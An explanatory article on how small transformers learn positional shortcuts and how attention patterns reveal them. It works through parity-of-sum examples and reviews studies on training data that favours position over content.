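# Positional shortcuts in small transformers and how to detect them from attention patterns

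## What is a positional shortcut, and how can attention carry it out?

A positional shortcut is a rule, unintended by the task's designers, by which a trained model bases its answer on the token at a particular position in the input. The position is either fixed or can be computed without regard to content. The model learns the rule because the token there happened to predict the right answer on most of the training data. It can still score well on any test drawn from the same distribution as the training data, but it fails on inputs where that token no longer predicts the answer. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of link between position and answer a spurious correlation, and a model's reliance on it shortcut learning.

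Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, offer an unusually direct way to look for positional shortcuts. Their central operation, attention, gives each position in the input a weight between 0 and 1, and anyone with access to the model can print these weights. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, preprint, July 2026) uses the weight on the first position as an indicator that a small transformer has learned to answer from the first number in a list. How much that weight can reveal depends on what attention computes and what other parts of the network compute.

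### From tokens to an answer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words, while in Chou and Hoang's models they are the integers from 0 to 19, plus a START and an END marker. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and from then on each position has its own running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its result to. A standard layer has an attention part, with one or more heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward part. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns a position's vector into a score for each possible answer. For a task with one answer per sequence, it is natural to take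 those scores at the final position.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues make the point with a transformer of zero layers, which can predict only from the token in front of it. The same reasoning has a consequence for positional shortcuts. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes the stream at the end of a one-layer model without feed-forward parts as

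$$x^{(1)} = x_{\text{embed}} + x_{\text{pos}} + \sum_{h} \text{out}_h ,$$

that is, token embedding plus position embedding plus the outputs of the heads. Suppose the answer comes from the END marker. Its token embedding is the same for every list, and so is its position embedding if all lists have the same length. Everything that distinguishes one list from another must therefore arrive through the heads. Adding feed-forward parts does not change this. A model that answers at END from the first integer has to fetch that integer's content by attention, in one step or several, though the weight involved need not be large.

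### The attention formula

Each head has three matrices that turn the stream $x_j$ at position $j$ into a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. To update position $i$, the head scores every position $j$ up to $i$ by the match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} ,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1, and the head takes the weighted sum of the values:

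$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{u \le i} \exp(s_{iu})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps $o_i$ back to the width of the stream, and the model adds the result to the stream at position $i$. The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones.

Elhage and colleagues base their analysis on splitting the formula into two halves. The QK circuit consists of the queries and keys, which set the attention weights and so determine how much the head takes from each position. The OV circuit consists of the values and the output matrix, which determine what the head passes on from those positions. To show that the halves can be studied separately, they propose a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen. In their simplified models,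 which have no feed-forward parts, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

The QK circuit is easier to inspect than the OV circuit. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the attention map already legible, since one can plot it and read it, and calls the OV circuit opaque, because nothing forces the coordinates of a value vector to correspond to anything a person could name. The plot shows how much a head attends to the first integer, which depends on QK, but not whether the head passes on that integer's parity, its size or almost nothing, which depends on OV.

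### How a model knows position

The attention formula does not depend on token order. If there is no causal mask and the tokens do not encode their positions, shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the prediction unchanged (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025, *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*). A positional shortcut therefore needs some source of position information.

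The simplest way to encode position is with a learned position embedding. The model learns one vector per position and adds the vector for position $t$ to the embedding of whatever token is there. Every key at position 1 then contains the same component, whichever integer the token represents, and a head can give the key a high score from that component alone.

Rotary encoding works differently. It leaves the stream alone and rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. Write $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$. Two rotations combine so that only their difference survives:

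$$(R_m q) \cdot (R_n k) = q^{\top} R_{n-m}\, k .$$

The score thus depends on the unrotated query and key and on the distance between them, not on either position by itself. A head can still carry out a first-element shortcut when all lists have the same length. In a list of five integers followed by END, the first integer is always five places before END, so a head tuned to that distance finds it every time. With lists of varying length, the same head would attend to other integers. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found heads tuned to distance in Gemma 7B, a language model from Google. These heads attend to the previous token or the current one almost regardless of content, and the paper traced them to the fastest rotations.

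The third and least obvious source is the causal mask. Suppose a head attends equally to every token it can see, and its value is 1 on START and 0 on all other tokens. At the $t$-th place it sees $t$ tokens, so its output is $1/t$, which reveals the position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves more generally that the first layer of a causal model with no position encoding can recover absolute position, and that later layers can use it to attend by relative distance. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) adds that a signal like $1/t$ is a weaker resource than explicit position embeddings. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that each token's absolute position can be estimated from the internal vectors of trained causal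 language models with no position encoding. The result did not extend to encoders trained to fill in masked words, which attend in both directions.

Zuo and colleagues suggest that the signal could also lie in how similar the vectors are to one another. Under the causal mask, neighbouring positions average over nearly the same earlier tokens, so their vectors come out similar. They measured how often the nearer of two positions had the more similar vector. In an untrained model on an addition task, this rate rose from 0.47 at the embeddings, about chance, to 0.99 after one layer of causal attention.

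Even rotary models get some absolute position from the causal mask. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point to the softmax denominator, which sums over more terms for later queries. The sum changes fastest over the first few positions. In three families of pretrained language models, they attributed between 49% and 80% of the absolute-position signal at the first five query positions to the mask, assuming that the contributions of the mask and the residual stream add up. Those percentages come from models with billions of parameters, but the denominator works the same way in a small model with a seven-token input, where every token is near the start.

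Without a position encoding, a model needs at least two layers to distinguish the first integer from the fourth using the causal mask. In a one-layer model, the keys depend only on the tokens, and END can attend to all of them, so the output at END is the same for every ordering of the list. With two layers, the first integer can attend only to START and itself in the first layer, and the second layer can use the resulting difference in its representation to identify it. Chou and Hoang do not name the position encoding of their models, but some of their one-layer models follow the first integer. If those models answer from the final position, they must have had a position encoding.

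### A worked example: the parity of a sum

In Chou and Hoang's task, the model receives five integers between 0 and 19. The true label is the parity of their sum (odd or even), and the shortcut is the parity of the first integer.

The list 7, 4, 12, 3, 9 is a shortcut-consistent example because its sum, 35, and its first integer are both odd, so the shortcut gives the right answer. Changing the last integer to 8 makes the sum 34, which is even, while the first integer is still odd. The shortcut now gives the wrong answer, so the new list is an anti-shortcut example. The two rules agree exactly when the other four integers add up to an even number. For integers drawn at random, that happens half the time, so the training lists must be selected to make the shortcut useful. The spurious ratio $r$ is the fraction of training examples on which the shortcut gives the true label. At $r = 0.9$, a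 model that uses only the first integer is right on 90% of its training data.

Suppose the model's input is START, the five integers and END, at positions 0 to 6. The first integer is then the second token, which matters when measuring attention to "the first position". Suppose also that an attention head has query and key vectors of length 4. The query at END is (8, 0, 0, 0). The position embedding for position 1 makes the key there (1, 0, 0, 0), and all other keys are zero. The dot product at position 1 is 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives a score of 4. Every other score is 0. The values are single numbers: +1 for an odd integer, −1 for an even one, and 0 for START and END.

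| Position | Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | START | 0 | 1 | 0.0165 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.901 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.0165 | −1 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0.0165 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.0165 | +1 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.0165 | +1 |
| 6 | END | 0 | 1 | 0.0165 | 0 |

The exponentials sum to 60.6, so the first integer gets 54.6/60.6, or about 90% of the weight. The weighted sum of the values is 0.901, because the contributions of the other four integers cancel out. If a positive output means "odd", the model is right. Replacing 9 with 8 doesn't change the weights, because the scores don't depend on which integer is in each position. The output drops to 0.868, so the model still answers "odd", which is now wrong.

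A weight well below 0.9 would have been enough. Each of the other four integers can offset the first by at most its own weight, so the first integer decides the answer on every possible list once its weight exceeds the other four combined. In this example that happens at 0.4, whereas uniform attention over seven tokens would give it 0.14. The 0.4 figure applies only to this head with these values, and a later layer could amplify a weaker signal. If all the values were 0, the head would still put 90% of its weight on the first integer but would contribute nothing to the answer.

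### What the errors reveal

A model's outputs alone can reveal the shortcut. Chou and Hoang use two test sets of 2,048 lists each, one containing only shortcut-consistent examples and the other only anti-shortcut examples. A model that has learned the sum rule gets both sets right, while one that guesses scores about 50% on each. A model that follows the first integer scores near 100% on the shortcut-consistent set and near 0% on the anti-shortcut set.

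Because there are only two classes, near-zero accuracy on the anti-shortcut examples means that the model's answer matches the parity of the first integer on nearly every one of them. A model that had learned nothing and was guessing would score around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points on 2,048 examples. If the same model is also nearly perfect on the shortcut-consistent set, its answers match the first integer's parity on nearly every list of both kinds, so it behaves almost exactly as the shortcut would.

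Scores in between are harder to interpret. A model that applies the sum rule to half of the anti-shortcut lists and the shortcut to the rest would score 50% on them, the same as a guesser. Their scores differ on the shortcut-consistent set, where the mixed model gets everything right and the guesser still gets about 50%. Chou and Hoang also train models to give the remainder of the sum after division by 3, where guessing yields about 33%. Low accuracy alone doesn't identify the rule in that task, because a wrong answer may be either of two remainders and only one of them is the shortcut's.

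None of this shows where in the network the rule is implemented. Two models could give identical answers on all 4,096 test lists, one using a single head that puts an attention weight of 0.9 on the first integer and the other using small attention weights whose effect a later layer amplifies.

### Positional rules that are not shortcuts

If the task in the worked example were changed to "give the parity of the first integer", the head in the table would be the correct solution, with the same weights and values. It was a shortcut because of the original label and training data in which the first integer usually agreed with that label.

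Many legitimate tasks require attending to a fixed position. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) uses skip-k copying, where the correct output is the token k places earlier, so a positional rule is enough. The same paper contrasts this with induction, where the model must find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. A purely positional rule can't solve induction, because where to look depends on the tokens themselves. Ordinary language models also contain positional heads, which are not in themselves a fault. Elhage and colleagues found a few in their one-layer models, including one that attends to either the current token or the one before it.

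A head that attends by position is at most evidence of a positional rule. To call that rule a shortcut, we need to know what the task requires and on which inputs the rule would give a different answer. Strong attention to the first token may not reflect a rule for answering at all, because in large language models that token often acts as an attention sink, receiving much of the attention weight but contributing little content.

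### Why researchers use small models

With five integers, the true labelling rule is known, whereas nobody can write one down for text scraped from the internet, which makes it hard to say which regularities there are spurious. There are 3.2 million possible lists, exactly half of them anti-shortcut, and a researcher can generate any number of either kind and choose $r$. Training also takes little enough compute to repeat, so Chou and Hoang train each main configuration from 30 random starting points, which shows whether an outcome is typical or a fluke of one run.

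The other reason to study small models is that their mechanisms are easier to inspect. Elhage and colleagues started with models of at most two layers for this purpose, when GPT-3 had 96. The largest models in Chou and Hoang's parity experiments have two layers with two heads each, so one can look at all four heads. Looking at every head still doesn't explain everything in the model. Elhage and colleagues left the feed-forward layers out of their toy models, partly because they had had much less success understanding them, but Chou and Hoang's models include them. And a head's behavior in a network 64 numbers wide, trained on one arithmetic task, can at best suggest a hypothesis about a language model with thousands of heads.

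## Why does training settle on position instead of content?

A training loss measures only how well a model's answers match the labels. If a positional rule and a content-based rule both give the right answer on every training example, the loss can't distinguish them, and the model learns whichever rule the weight updates strengthen more. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) built such a task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* and worked out when a one-layer transformer learns each rule.

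### A copying task with two solutions

Each sequence contains a special trigger token twice. The model reads up to the second trigger and has to output whatever token followed the first one. With X as the trigger, a training sequence could be

K C B X F D A E X

and the right output is F. Three filler tokens come before the first trigger, and three more stand between F and the second trigger. Kawata and colleagues write $\ell$ for the filler length. In their training data the two stretches of filler always have equal length, although $\ell$ may differ from one sequence to the next.

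Counting positions from 1, the first trigger is at $\ell + 1$, the answer at $\ell + 2$ and the second trigger at $T = 2\ell + 3$. The answer is therefore always at $(T+1)/2$, the exact middle of the sequence. A model can get every training sequence right by copying the middle token, without using the trigger at all. The spurious ratio $r$ is 1, so the training data contain no anti-shortcut examples. To make one, move the first trigger:

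K X F C B D A E X

The sequence still has nine tokens and the answer is still F, but the token in the middle is now B.

The content-based alternative is an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. This normally takes two layers. In the first layer, a head attends from each position to the one before it and adds the previous token's identity to the current position's vector, so the vector at F also contains the information that X came before it. In the second layer, the head at the final X gives a high score to any position whose preceding token was X, so it attends to F. This works equally well on both sequences above because the distance between the two triggers doesn't matter.

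With ordinary embeddings, a single layer isn't enough. The key at F contains F and its position but nothing about the neighbouring token, so a head could find the earlier X by content but would then copy X itself. Kawata and colleagues wanted to analyse one layer, and they got around the problem by putting the previous token into the input. If $z_t$ is the token at position $t$, its embedding is

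$$x_t = \begin{bmatrix} p_t \\ e_{z_t} \\ e_{z_{t-1}} \end{bmatrix},$$

where each part is a list of zeros with a single 1, marking the position, the current token and the previous token. The model thus gets the first half of the induction mechanism for free. An ordinary transformer has to learn that half, so if anything the setup favours content.

### How one gradient step strengthens both rules

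The model has a single query-key matrix $W_{KQ}$ in place of separate query and key matrices. The attention score from the final position $T$ to position $j$ is $x_j^{\top} W_{KQ}\, x_T$. A value matrix $W_V$ turns the attended vectors directly into scores for the possible answers. Both matrices start at zero, and training takes one gradient step on $W_V$, then one large gradient step on $W_{KQ}$.

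While $W_{KQ}$ is zero, every position gets the same attention weight, $1/T$. The right answer always appears in the sequence, after the first trigger, whereas any other non-trigger token appears only by chance. So the first training step on $W_V$ mainly links each input token to the same token as an output. After this step, attending to a token makes the model more likely to output it.

The second step raises the scores of positions from which copying would help. There are two of them: position $\ell+2$ holds the answer, and the embedding at $\ell+3$ contains the answer as its previous token. The gradient links the features of these positions to the features of the final position, averaged over the training sequences. The answer and the filler change from sequence to sequence, so their contributions nearly vanish in the average. Suppose there is only one filler length and one trigger, $w$.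 Write $e_w^{\text{cur}}$ for the feature "the current token is $w$" and $e_w^{\text{prev}}$ for "the previous token was $w$". Then

$$W_{KQ} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{T}\Big[\underbrace{(p_{\ell+2}+p_{\ell+3})\,p_T^{\top}}_{\text{position to position}} \;+\; \underbrace{e_w^{\text{prev}}\,(e_w^{\text{cur}})^{\top}}_{\text{token to token}}\Big] \;+\; \text{cross terms}.$$

The position-to-position term is the shortcut. When the sequence ends at position $T$, this term raises the scores of positions $\ell+2$ and $\ell+3$, regardless of the tokens there. The token-to-token term is the induction head. When the current token is $w$, this term raises the score of any position right after another $w$. The cross terms link a position on one side to a token on the other.

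One gradient step produces both rules because the middle position and the position after the trigger are the same in the training data, and the gradient strengthens every feature that regularly marks that position. The rules give different outputs only when the two positions differ, as in K X F C B D A E X. On this sequence, in a model trained with $\ell = 3$, the positional term raises the scores of positions 5 and 6. Both favour the output B, position 6 because it records the previous token. The token-to-token term raises the score of position 3, which favours F.

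With one filler length and one trigger, both terms have the same coefficient, $1/T$, but varying the filler length makes the coefficients differ. Let $q_\ell$ be the fraction of training sequences with filler length $\ell$, and let $T(\ell) = 2\ell+3$. Each length links a different pair of positions (9 to 5 for $\ell = 3$, 11 to 6 for $\ell = 4$, 13 to 7 for $\ell = 5$) with strength $q_\ell / T(\ell)$. A test sequence that ends at position 9 uses only the link from 9. The token-to-token link is the same for every length, so every training sequence strengthens it, and its total strength is $\sum_\ell q_\ell / T(\ell)$.

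Having more trigger tokens favors position over content. If there are $N_{\text{trg}}$ triggers, each with its own token-to-token link, only one training sequence in $N_{\text{trg}}$ strengthens a given link. The positional links keep their full strength because they don't depend on the trigger.

In one example, Kawata and colleagues trained the model with two triggers, once with $\ell$ fixed at 3 and once with $\ell$ drawn uniformly from 3 to 8. Without the cross terms and a factor common to each row, the formula gives the following strengths.

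| Filler lengths in training | Strongest positional link | Token-to-token link for each trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1/9 = 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8, equally often | 0.019 | 0.038 |

In the model trained on a single length, the positional link is twice as strong as the token-to-token link, but in the model trained on six lengths it is only half as strong. Heat maps of the trained query-key matrices show the same reversal. The link from position 9 to position 5 stands out in the single-length model. In the six-length model, the links between triggers dominate, and the positional links are faint and spread along a line.

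### The max-sum ratio

To summarise this competition in one number, Kawata and colleagues divide the strongest positional link by the sum that feeds the token-to-token link. They also replace $T(\ell)$ by $\ell$, which changes the result by no more than a constant factor. They call the outcome the max-sum ratio:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell} .$$

A high $R$ means that one filler length dominates and the positional signal is concentrated. If all sequences have filler length 1, the maximum and the sum are the same and $R = 1$, as for any other single length. For lengths drawn uniformly from 1 to 5, the equal fractions cancel:

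$$R = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15} = \frac{1}{2.283} \approx 0.44 .$$

For lengths drawn uniformly from 10 to 14,

$$R = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.0909 + 0.0833 + 0.0769 + 0.0714} = \frac{0.1}{0.4226} \approx 0.24 .$$

Both distributions contain five equally common lengths, but $R$ is much lower for lengths 10 to 14 than for lengths 1 to 5 because of the division by $\ell$. At the start of training the model spreads its attention evenly, so each position in a short sequence gets a larger share and produces a larger update. The shortest sequences therefore dominate in the range from 1 to 5. In the range from 10 to 14, all lengths count almost equally, and $R$ is close to 0.2, the lowest value possible with five lengths.

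Part of the gap between 0.44 and 0.24 comes from replacing $2\ell+3$ with $\ell$, which is a rough approximation when the filler is short. With $2\ell+3$, the two values are 0.32 and 0.23. The examples with filler lengths starting at 1 only illustrate the formula, since the proofs assume lengths of at least 4.

Adding lengths to a range that starts at 1 lowers $R$ very slowly, because the sum grows only logarithmically. A uniform distribution starting at 1 must include all lengths up to 12,367 to reach $R = 0.1$, while one starting at 10 needs only the 17 lengths from 10 to 26. But longer sequences require more computation, since attention scales with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues therefore looked for the distribution that minimizes the average of $\ell^2$ while keeping $R$ at or below $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. The solution uses the lengths from 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$, with probabilities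 proportional to length. For five triggers, length 5 is five times as common as length 1.

| Filler lengths | $R$ | Average of $\ell^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 5, equally often | 0.44 | 11 |
| 10 to 14, equally often | 0.24 | 146 |
| 1 to 5, in proportion to length | 0.20 | 15 |

A dataset can include short sequences and still discourage the shortcut, as long as they are rare enough. The calculation counts only the compute per sequence, so the best distribution could be different if it also counted the number of sequences needed for training.

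### The threshold and its assumptions

For a model trained on unlimited data, the main theorem gives two bounds on $R$, both of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. If $R$ is below the lower bound, the trained model gives the right answer on every sequence of the task up to the maximum length, including those with unequal stretches of filler. If $R$ is above the upper bound, the model fails on some sequences. A second theorem gives the same kind of threshold for a finite number of training sequences.

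The theorem gives bounds on $R$ of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, but not their constants. With ten triggers, the bounds are unknown multiples of 0.1, so one can't tell from $R = 0.24$ which rule the model will learn. The theorem does establish that with twice as many triggers, $R$ has to be about half as large. The failure result guarantees failure on only some shifted sequences. In the proof's example, the first and second stretches consist of one repeated filler token, the true answer is away from the middle, and the model outputs the filler token.

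The theorem depends on several simplifications. The model has one layer, and its embedding includes the previous token and a separate feature for each absolute position. Each matrix gets a single gradient step from zero, with learning rates large enough that the softmax gives nearly all of the attention weight to a position with a moderately higher score. The vocabulary has to be much larger than both the number of triggers and the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues leave relative position encodings for future work. These could change the result, because the answer is $\ell+1$ places before the second trigger, and that distance is constant only when the filler length is constant.

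The analysis of a single gradient step is worth taking seriously, even though full training takes thousands, because both rules fit the training data perfectly in this task. Once a model has learned either rule, its loss is close to zero and later steps have little left to correct, so an early lead could well last, though only experiments can show whether it does.

### What the trained models did

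Kawata and colleagues first trained the one-layer model as in the theory, on 8,192 sequences at a time, with different combinations of minimum and maximum filler length between 3 and 15. They tested each model on 1,024 sequences with the first trigger moved from its usual position. Accuracy tended to rise with the maximum filler length, and with more triggers it took a wider range of lengths to reach high accuracy, as the theory predicts.

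The models made two kinds of error. One was to output the middle token, which is the shortcut described above. The other was to output the token at the position where the answer stood in the shortest training sequences, wherever the second trigger was. For a model trained on lengths 3 to 8, that would be position 5. The cross terms account for this second error because they let the trigger token itself raise the scores of positions that held the answer in training, and the shortest sequences produce the strongest such links. The first error follows a rule with a computable position, while the second uses a fixed position, like the first-integer shortcut in the parity task. Both errors became rarer as the range of lengths grew.

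In a second experiment, Kawata and colleagues dropped most of the simplifications. They used a three-layer transformer with separate query and key matrices, feed-forward parts and residual connections, and used AdamW, a standard optimiser, to train all the weights together. They also left out the previous-token part of the embedding, so the model had to learn the whole induction mechanism. The filler length ranged from 4 to 40. More varied lengths again raised accuracy on the shifted sequences and reduced positional errors, but the change was more gradual than in the one-layer model.

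This is decent evidence that variety in length matters in practice, especially because these models fall outside the theory's assumptions. Their longest sequences had 83 tokens up to the second trigger, drawn from a vocabulary of only 32. However, all the three-layer models had a single trigger, so the experiment didn't test the part of the theorem that relates the threshold to the number of triggers. Training also stopped as soon as accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%, so it's unclear whether longer training would have strengthened the induction head or the shortcut.

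### When the amount of data decides

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, had already described a model in which the number of training examples causes a switch from position to content. They call content-based attention "semantic", although their tokens have no everyday meaning. Each token is a vector of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution, and two tokens form a "sentence".

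The labels come from a fixed attention layer, the teacher, and a second attention layer, the student, learns to reproduce them. If $x$ is the sentence, with one token per row, the teacher outputs

$$y = \Big[(1-\omega)\,\text{softmax}\Big(\tfrac{1}{d}\, x Q_\star Q_\star^{\top} x^{\top}\Big) + \omega A\Big]\, x .$$

The expression in square brackets is a 2 × 2 table of attention weights, which sets how much each token weights itself and the other token. Its softmax part depends on the tokens through a hidden vector $Q_\star$. The matrix $A$ depends only on position, and in the main example it gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. The number $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the target is positional.

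The student has the form

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}\Big(\tfrac{1}{d}\,(x+p)\,Q Q^{\top} (x+p)^{\top}\Big)(x+p),$$

with one trainable vector $Q$ that serves for both queries and keys, and no value matrix. The position encoding $p$ adds 1 to every number in the first token and subtracts 1 from every number in the second.

Everything the student learns is thus in the direction of $Q$. If $Q$ points along the position encoding, the first token tends to have a positive projection onto $Q$ and the second a negative one. A token's score with itself is its projection squared, which is positive, while its score with the other token is the product of their projections, which is negative when the signs differ. Each token then attends mostly to itself, largely regardless of content. If $Q$ points along $Q_\star$ instead, the student computes content scores like the teacher's.

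Cui and colleagues found that the training loss has a minimum for each of these solutions. At the positional minimum, $Q$ overlaps with the position encoding and not with $Q_\star$, and at the semantic minimum the reverse is true. The positional minimum has the lower loss when the sample complexity $\alpha = n/d$, the number of training sentences divided by the length of the token vectors, is below a critical value $\alpha_c$. Above $\alpha_c$, the semantic minimum has the lower loss. The critical value grows with $\omega$ because a more positional target leaves less content to detect, so the student needs more examples.

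The sharp switch is a result for the limit in which $n$ and $d$ both go to infinity at a fixed ratio. The derivation uses methods from statistical physics and assumes that a certain iterative algorithm converges, so it is not a complete proof, but simulations with $d = 1{,}000$ agreed well with it. Cui and colleagues also tried correlated tokens, separate query and key weights, and a trainable value matrix. The switch remained in each case, though it took more data with correlated tokens or separate weights.

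### Comparison with a purely positional model

To measure how much the content-based solution helps, Cui and colleagues compared the student with a baseline that can't use content. The baseline multiplies every sentence by the same trainable 2 × 2 matrix. Training finds the best fixed values for its four weights, which are the teacher's attention weights averaged over all sentences.

Below $\alpha_c$, in the main example with $\omega = 0.3$, the attention student used position but did worse than this baseline, which is designed to use only position. This is probably because the student's scores always include the projections of the random tokens onto $Q$, which add noise to weights that should be constant. The student beat the baseline only above a second value of $\alpha$, which was at least as high as $\alpha_c$ in every setting that Cui and colleagues tried. When $\alpha$ is between these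 two values, the content-based minimum has the lower training loss, but the student still makes larger errors on new sentences than the baseline does.

These results describe the location and depth of the minima, but not whether training reaches the deeper one. In the main simulations, Cui and colleagues started the student either at the position encoding or at $Q_\star$, and starting at $Q_\star$ requires knowing the answer in advance. When they started from random weights and used the Adam optimiser, with $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 100$, some runs ended at the positional minimum and others at the semantic one. For larger $d$, runs reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and many reached neither. So the best available solution changes at $\alpha_c$, but an actual training run may not find it.

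A counting task in the same paper shows that a positional solution needn't be worse. Given a sequence of 15 letters, the model outputs how often each letter occurs in it. Cui and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with feed-forward weights twice, once with attention scores that couldn't depend on token identity and once with scores that couldn't depend on position. Both versions exceeded 99.8% accuracy on test sequences, so the positional attention here isn't a shortcut. In the positional version, attention combined the tokens in nearly the same way for every input and the feed-forward part did the counting. In the other version, identical letters attended to one another. Both mechanisms remained after the restrictions were lifted and training continued for 100 more passes through the data.

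### Variety or quantity

In both accounts, position takes less data to learn than content. In the copying task, every sequence of a given length strengthens the same positional link, whichever trigger it contains, while only the sequences that contain a given trigger strengthen that trigger's token-to-token link. In the two-token model, the position encoding is identical in every sentence, whereas the student has to estimate the direction of $Q_\star$ among $d$ dimensions, which plausibly explains why the data required grow in proportion to $d$.

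The remedies differ, however. Kawata and colleagues' main theorem already assumes unlimited data, so adding more sequences with the same filler length would never remove the shortcut, and the mix of lengths has to change. Cui and colleagues keep the sentence distribution fixed, and enough examples from it make the content-based solution the better fit.

The difference depends on whether the positional rule makes mistakes on the training data. In the copying task it makes none, so more of the same data provides no evidence against it. In the two-token model, position accounts for only part of the target as long as $\omega$ is below 1. The remaining error looks like noise when there are few examples, but with enough of them it becomes clear that content matters too. The positional solution there is a crude approximation whose error can be measured on ordinary data, while the copying task requires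 the shifted sequences.

Chou and Hoang's parity task partly resembles the setting of each theory. At a spurious ratio of 0.9, a tenth of the training lists contradict the shortcut, so more data might help. But the first integer is always in the same place, so nothing dilutes the positional signal the way varied filler does. Neither theory covers this combination, and label balance and model depth also affect what the model learns here.

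## What happens when the first element usually predicts the answer?

Chou and Hoang's two-layer models were more likely to learn the sum rule when the first integer predicted the label more often, the opposite of what one might expect. None of them fully learned the rule when the first integer's parity matched the label on half of the training lists, but most did when it matched on 90%. The one-layer models rarely learned the rule at 90%.

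### The design

The parity task with a first-integer shortcut is one of four tasks that Chou and Hoang used. All four use the same kind of five-integer list. The label is either the parity of the sum or the sum's remainder after division by 3. The shortcut applies the same operation to a single integer, either the first or the largest. The largest integer can be anywhere in the list, so a model has to find it by size.

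Each training set contains 16,384 lists, about 0.5% of all possible ones. At $r = 0.5$, half of the lists contradict the shortcut, while at $r = 0.9$ only about 1,640 do. The transformers have one or two layers, one or two heads per layer and a width of 64. Chou and Hoang trained each model for 15,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and used 30 random seeds for every configuration of the four main tasks. They also tried weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, at strengths of 0.1 and 0.4. The results below use 0.1, except for a few comparisons with 0.4.

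Chou and Hoang judge success on only one of the two test sets, the anti-shortcut one. They say that a model generalises if its accuracy on that set reaches 100% at any logged epoch.

### Parity with a first-integer shortcut

The table gives the share of the 30 seeds that generalised when the label was the parity of the sum and the shortcut was the parity of the first integer.

| Model | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
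|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 3% | 23% | 7% |
| One layer, two heads | 3% | 33% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 0% | 53% | 67% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 67% | 77% |

With 30 seeds, the gap between 67% and 77% is smaller than its standard error, so the table doesn't show that a second head helps a two-layer model at $r = 0.9$, or that $r = 0.9$ is better than $r = 0.7$ for the model with two heads. The rise from 0% at $r = 0.5$ and the difference between one and two layers at $r = 0.9$ are both far too large to be due to chance.

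The one-layer models did best at $r = 0.7$. At $r = 0.9$, those with two heads averaged 4.4% on the anti-shortcut set, so they gave the shortcut's answer on nearly every list. The one-layer models' attention to the first token nevertheless stayed low. Stronger weight decay made the one-layer models even worse, and only 2 of the 180 runs across both head counts and all three ratios generalised. The two-layer, two-head models kept roughly the same pattern, with 0%, 73% and 67%.

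Seeing more anti-shortcut lists didn't help the models generalise. The two-layer models at $r = 0.5$ saw five times as many of these lists as those at $r = 0.9$, but none of them generalised.

### Successes that don't last

The criterion requires a model to get every list in the anti-shortcut set right, but only at one point in training. In the largest-integer parity task, one run of a one-layer model reached 99.95% on this set (2,047 of 2,048 lists) near epoch 2,400, then fell back to 3%. Chou and Hoang count it as a failure, but it would have counted as a success despite the collapse if it had got one more list right.

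Such collapses can be common. On the same task with a weight decay of 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head models generalised at $r = 0.9$, but 15 of them later returned to near-shortcut performance and only 6 remained stable. The 77% in the table is the share of runs that reached perfect accuracy at some point, so the share that ended training with the sum rule could be lower.

The number of models that recover from the shortcut also depends on how long they train. In the largest-integer task at $r = 0.9$, accuracy on the shortcut-consistent lists was nearly perfect by the first logged epoch, while accuracy on the anti-shortcut lists stayed near zero. The two-layer models that recovered began to do so anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs into training. With a limit of 5,000 epochs, some of the late successes would have counted as failures, and with a longer limit than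 the one used, more models might have recovered.

### Why distance from chance seems to matter

For parity, $r = 0.5$ is both an even split and the level of chance agreement, so the parity results alone can't show which of the two prevents generalisation. Tasks that use remainders after division by 3 can separate the two, because their chance agreement is one third. Chou and Hoang trained models on these tasks at $r = 0.15$, 0.33 and 0.50, again with the first integer as the shortcut.

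| Model | $r = 0.15$ | $r = 0.33$ | $r = 0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 23% | 37% | 37% |
| One layer, two heads | 30% | 0% | 7% |
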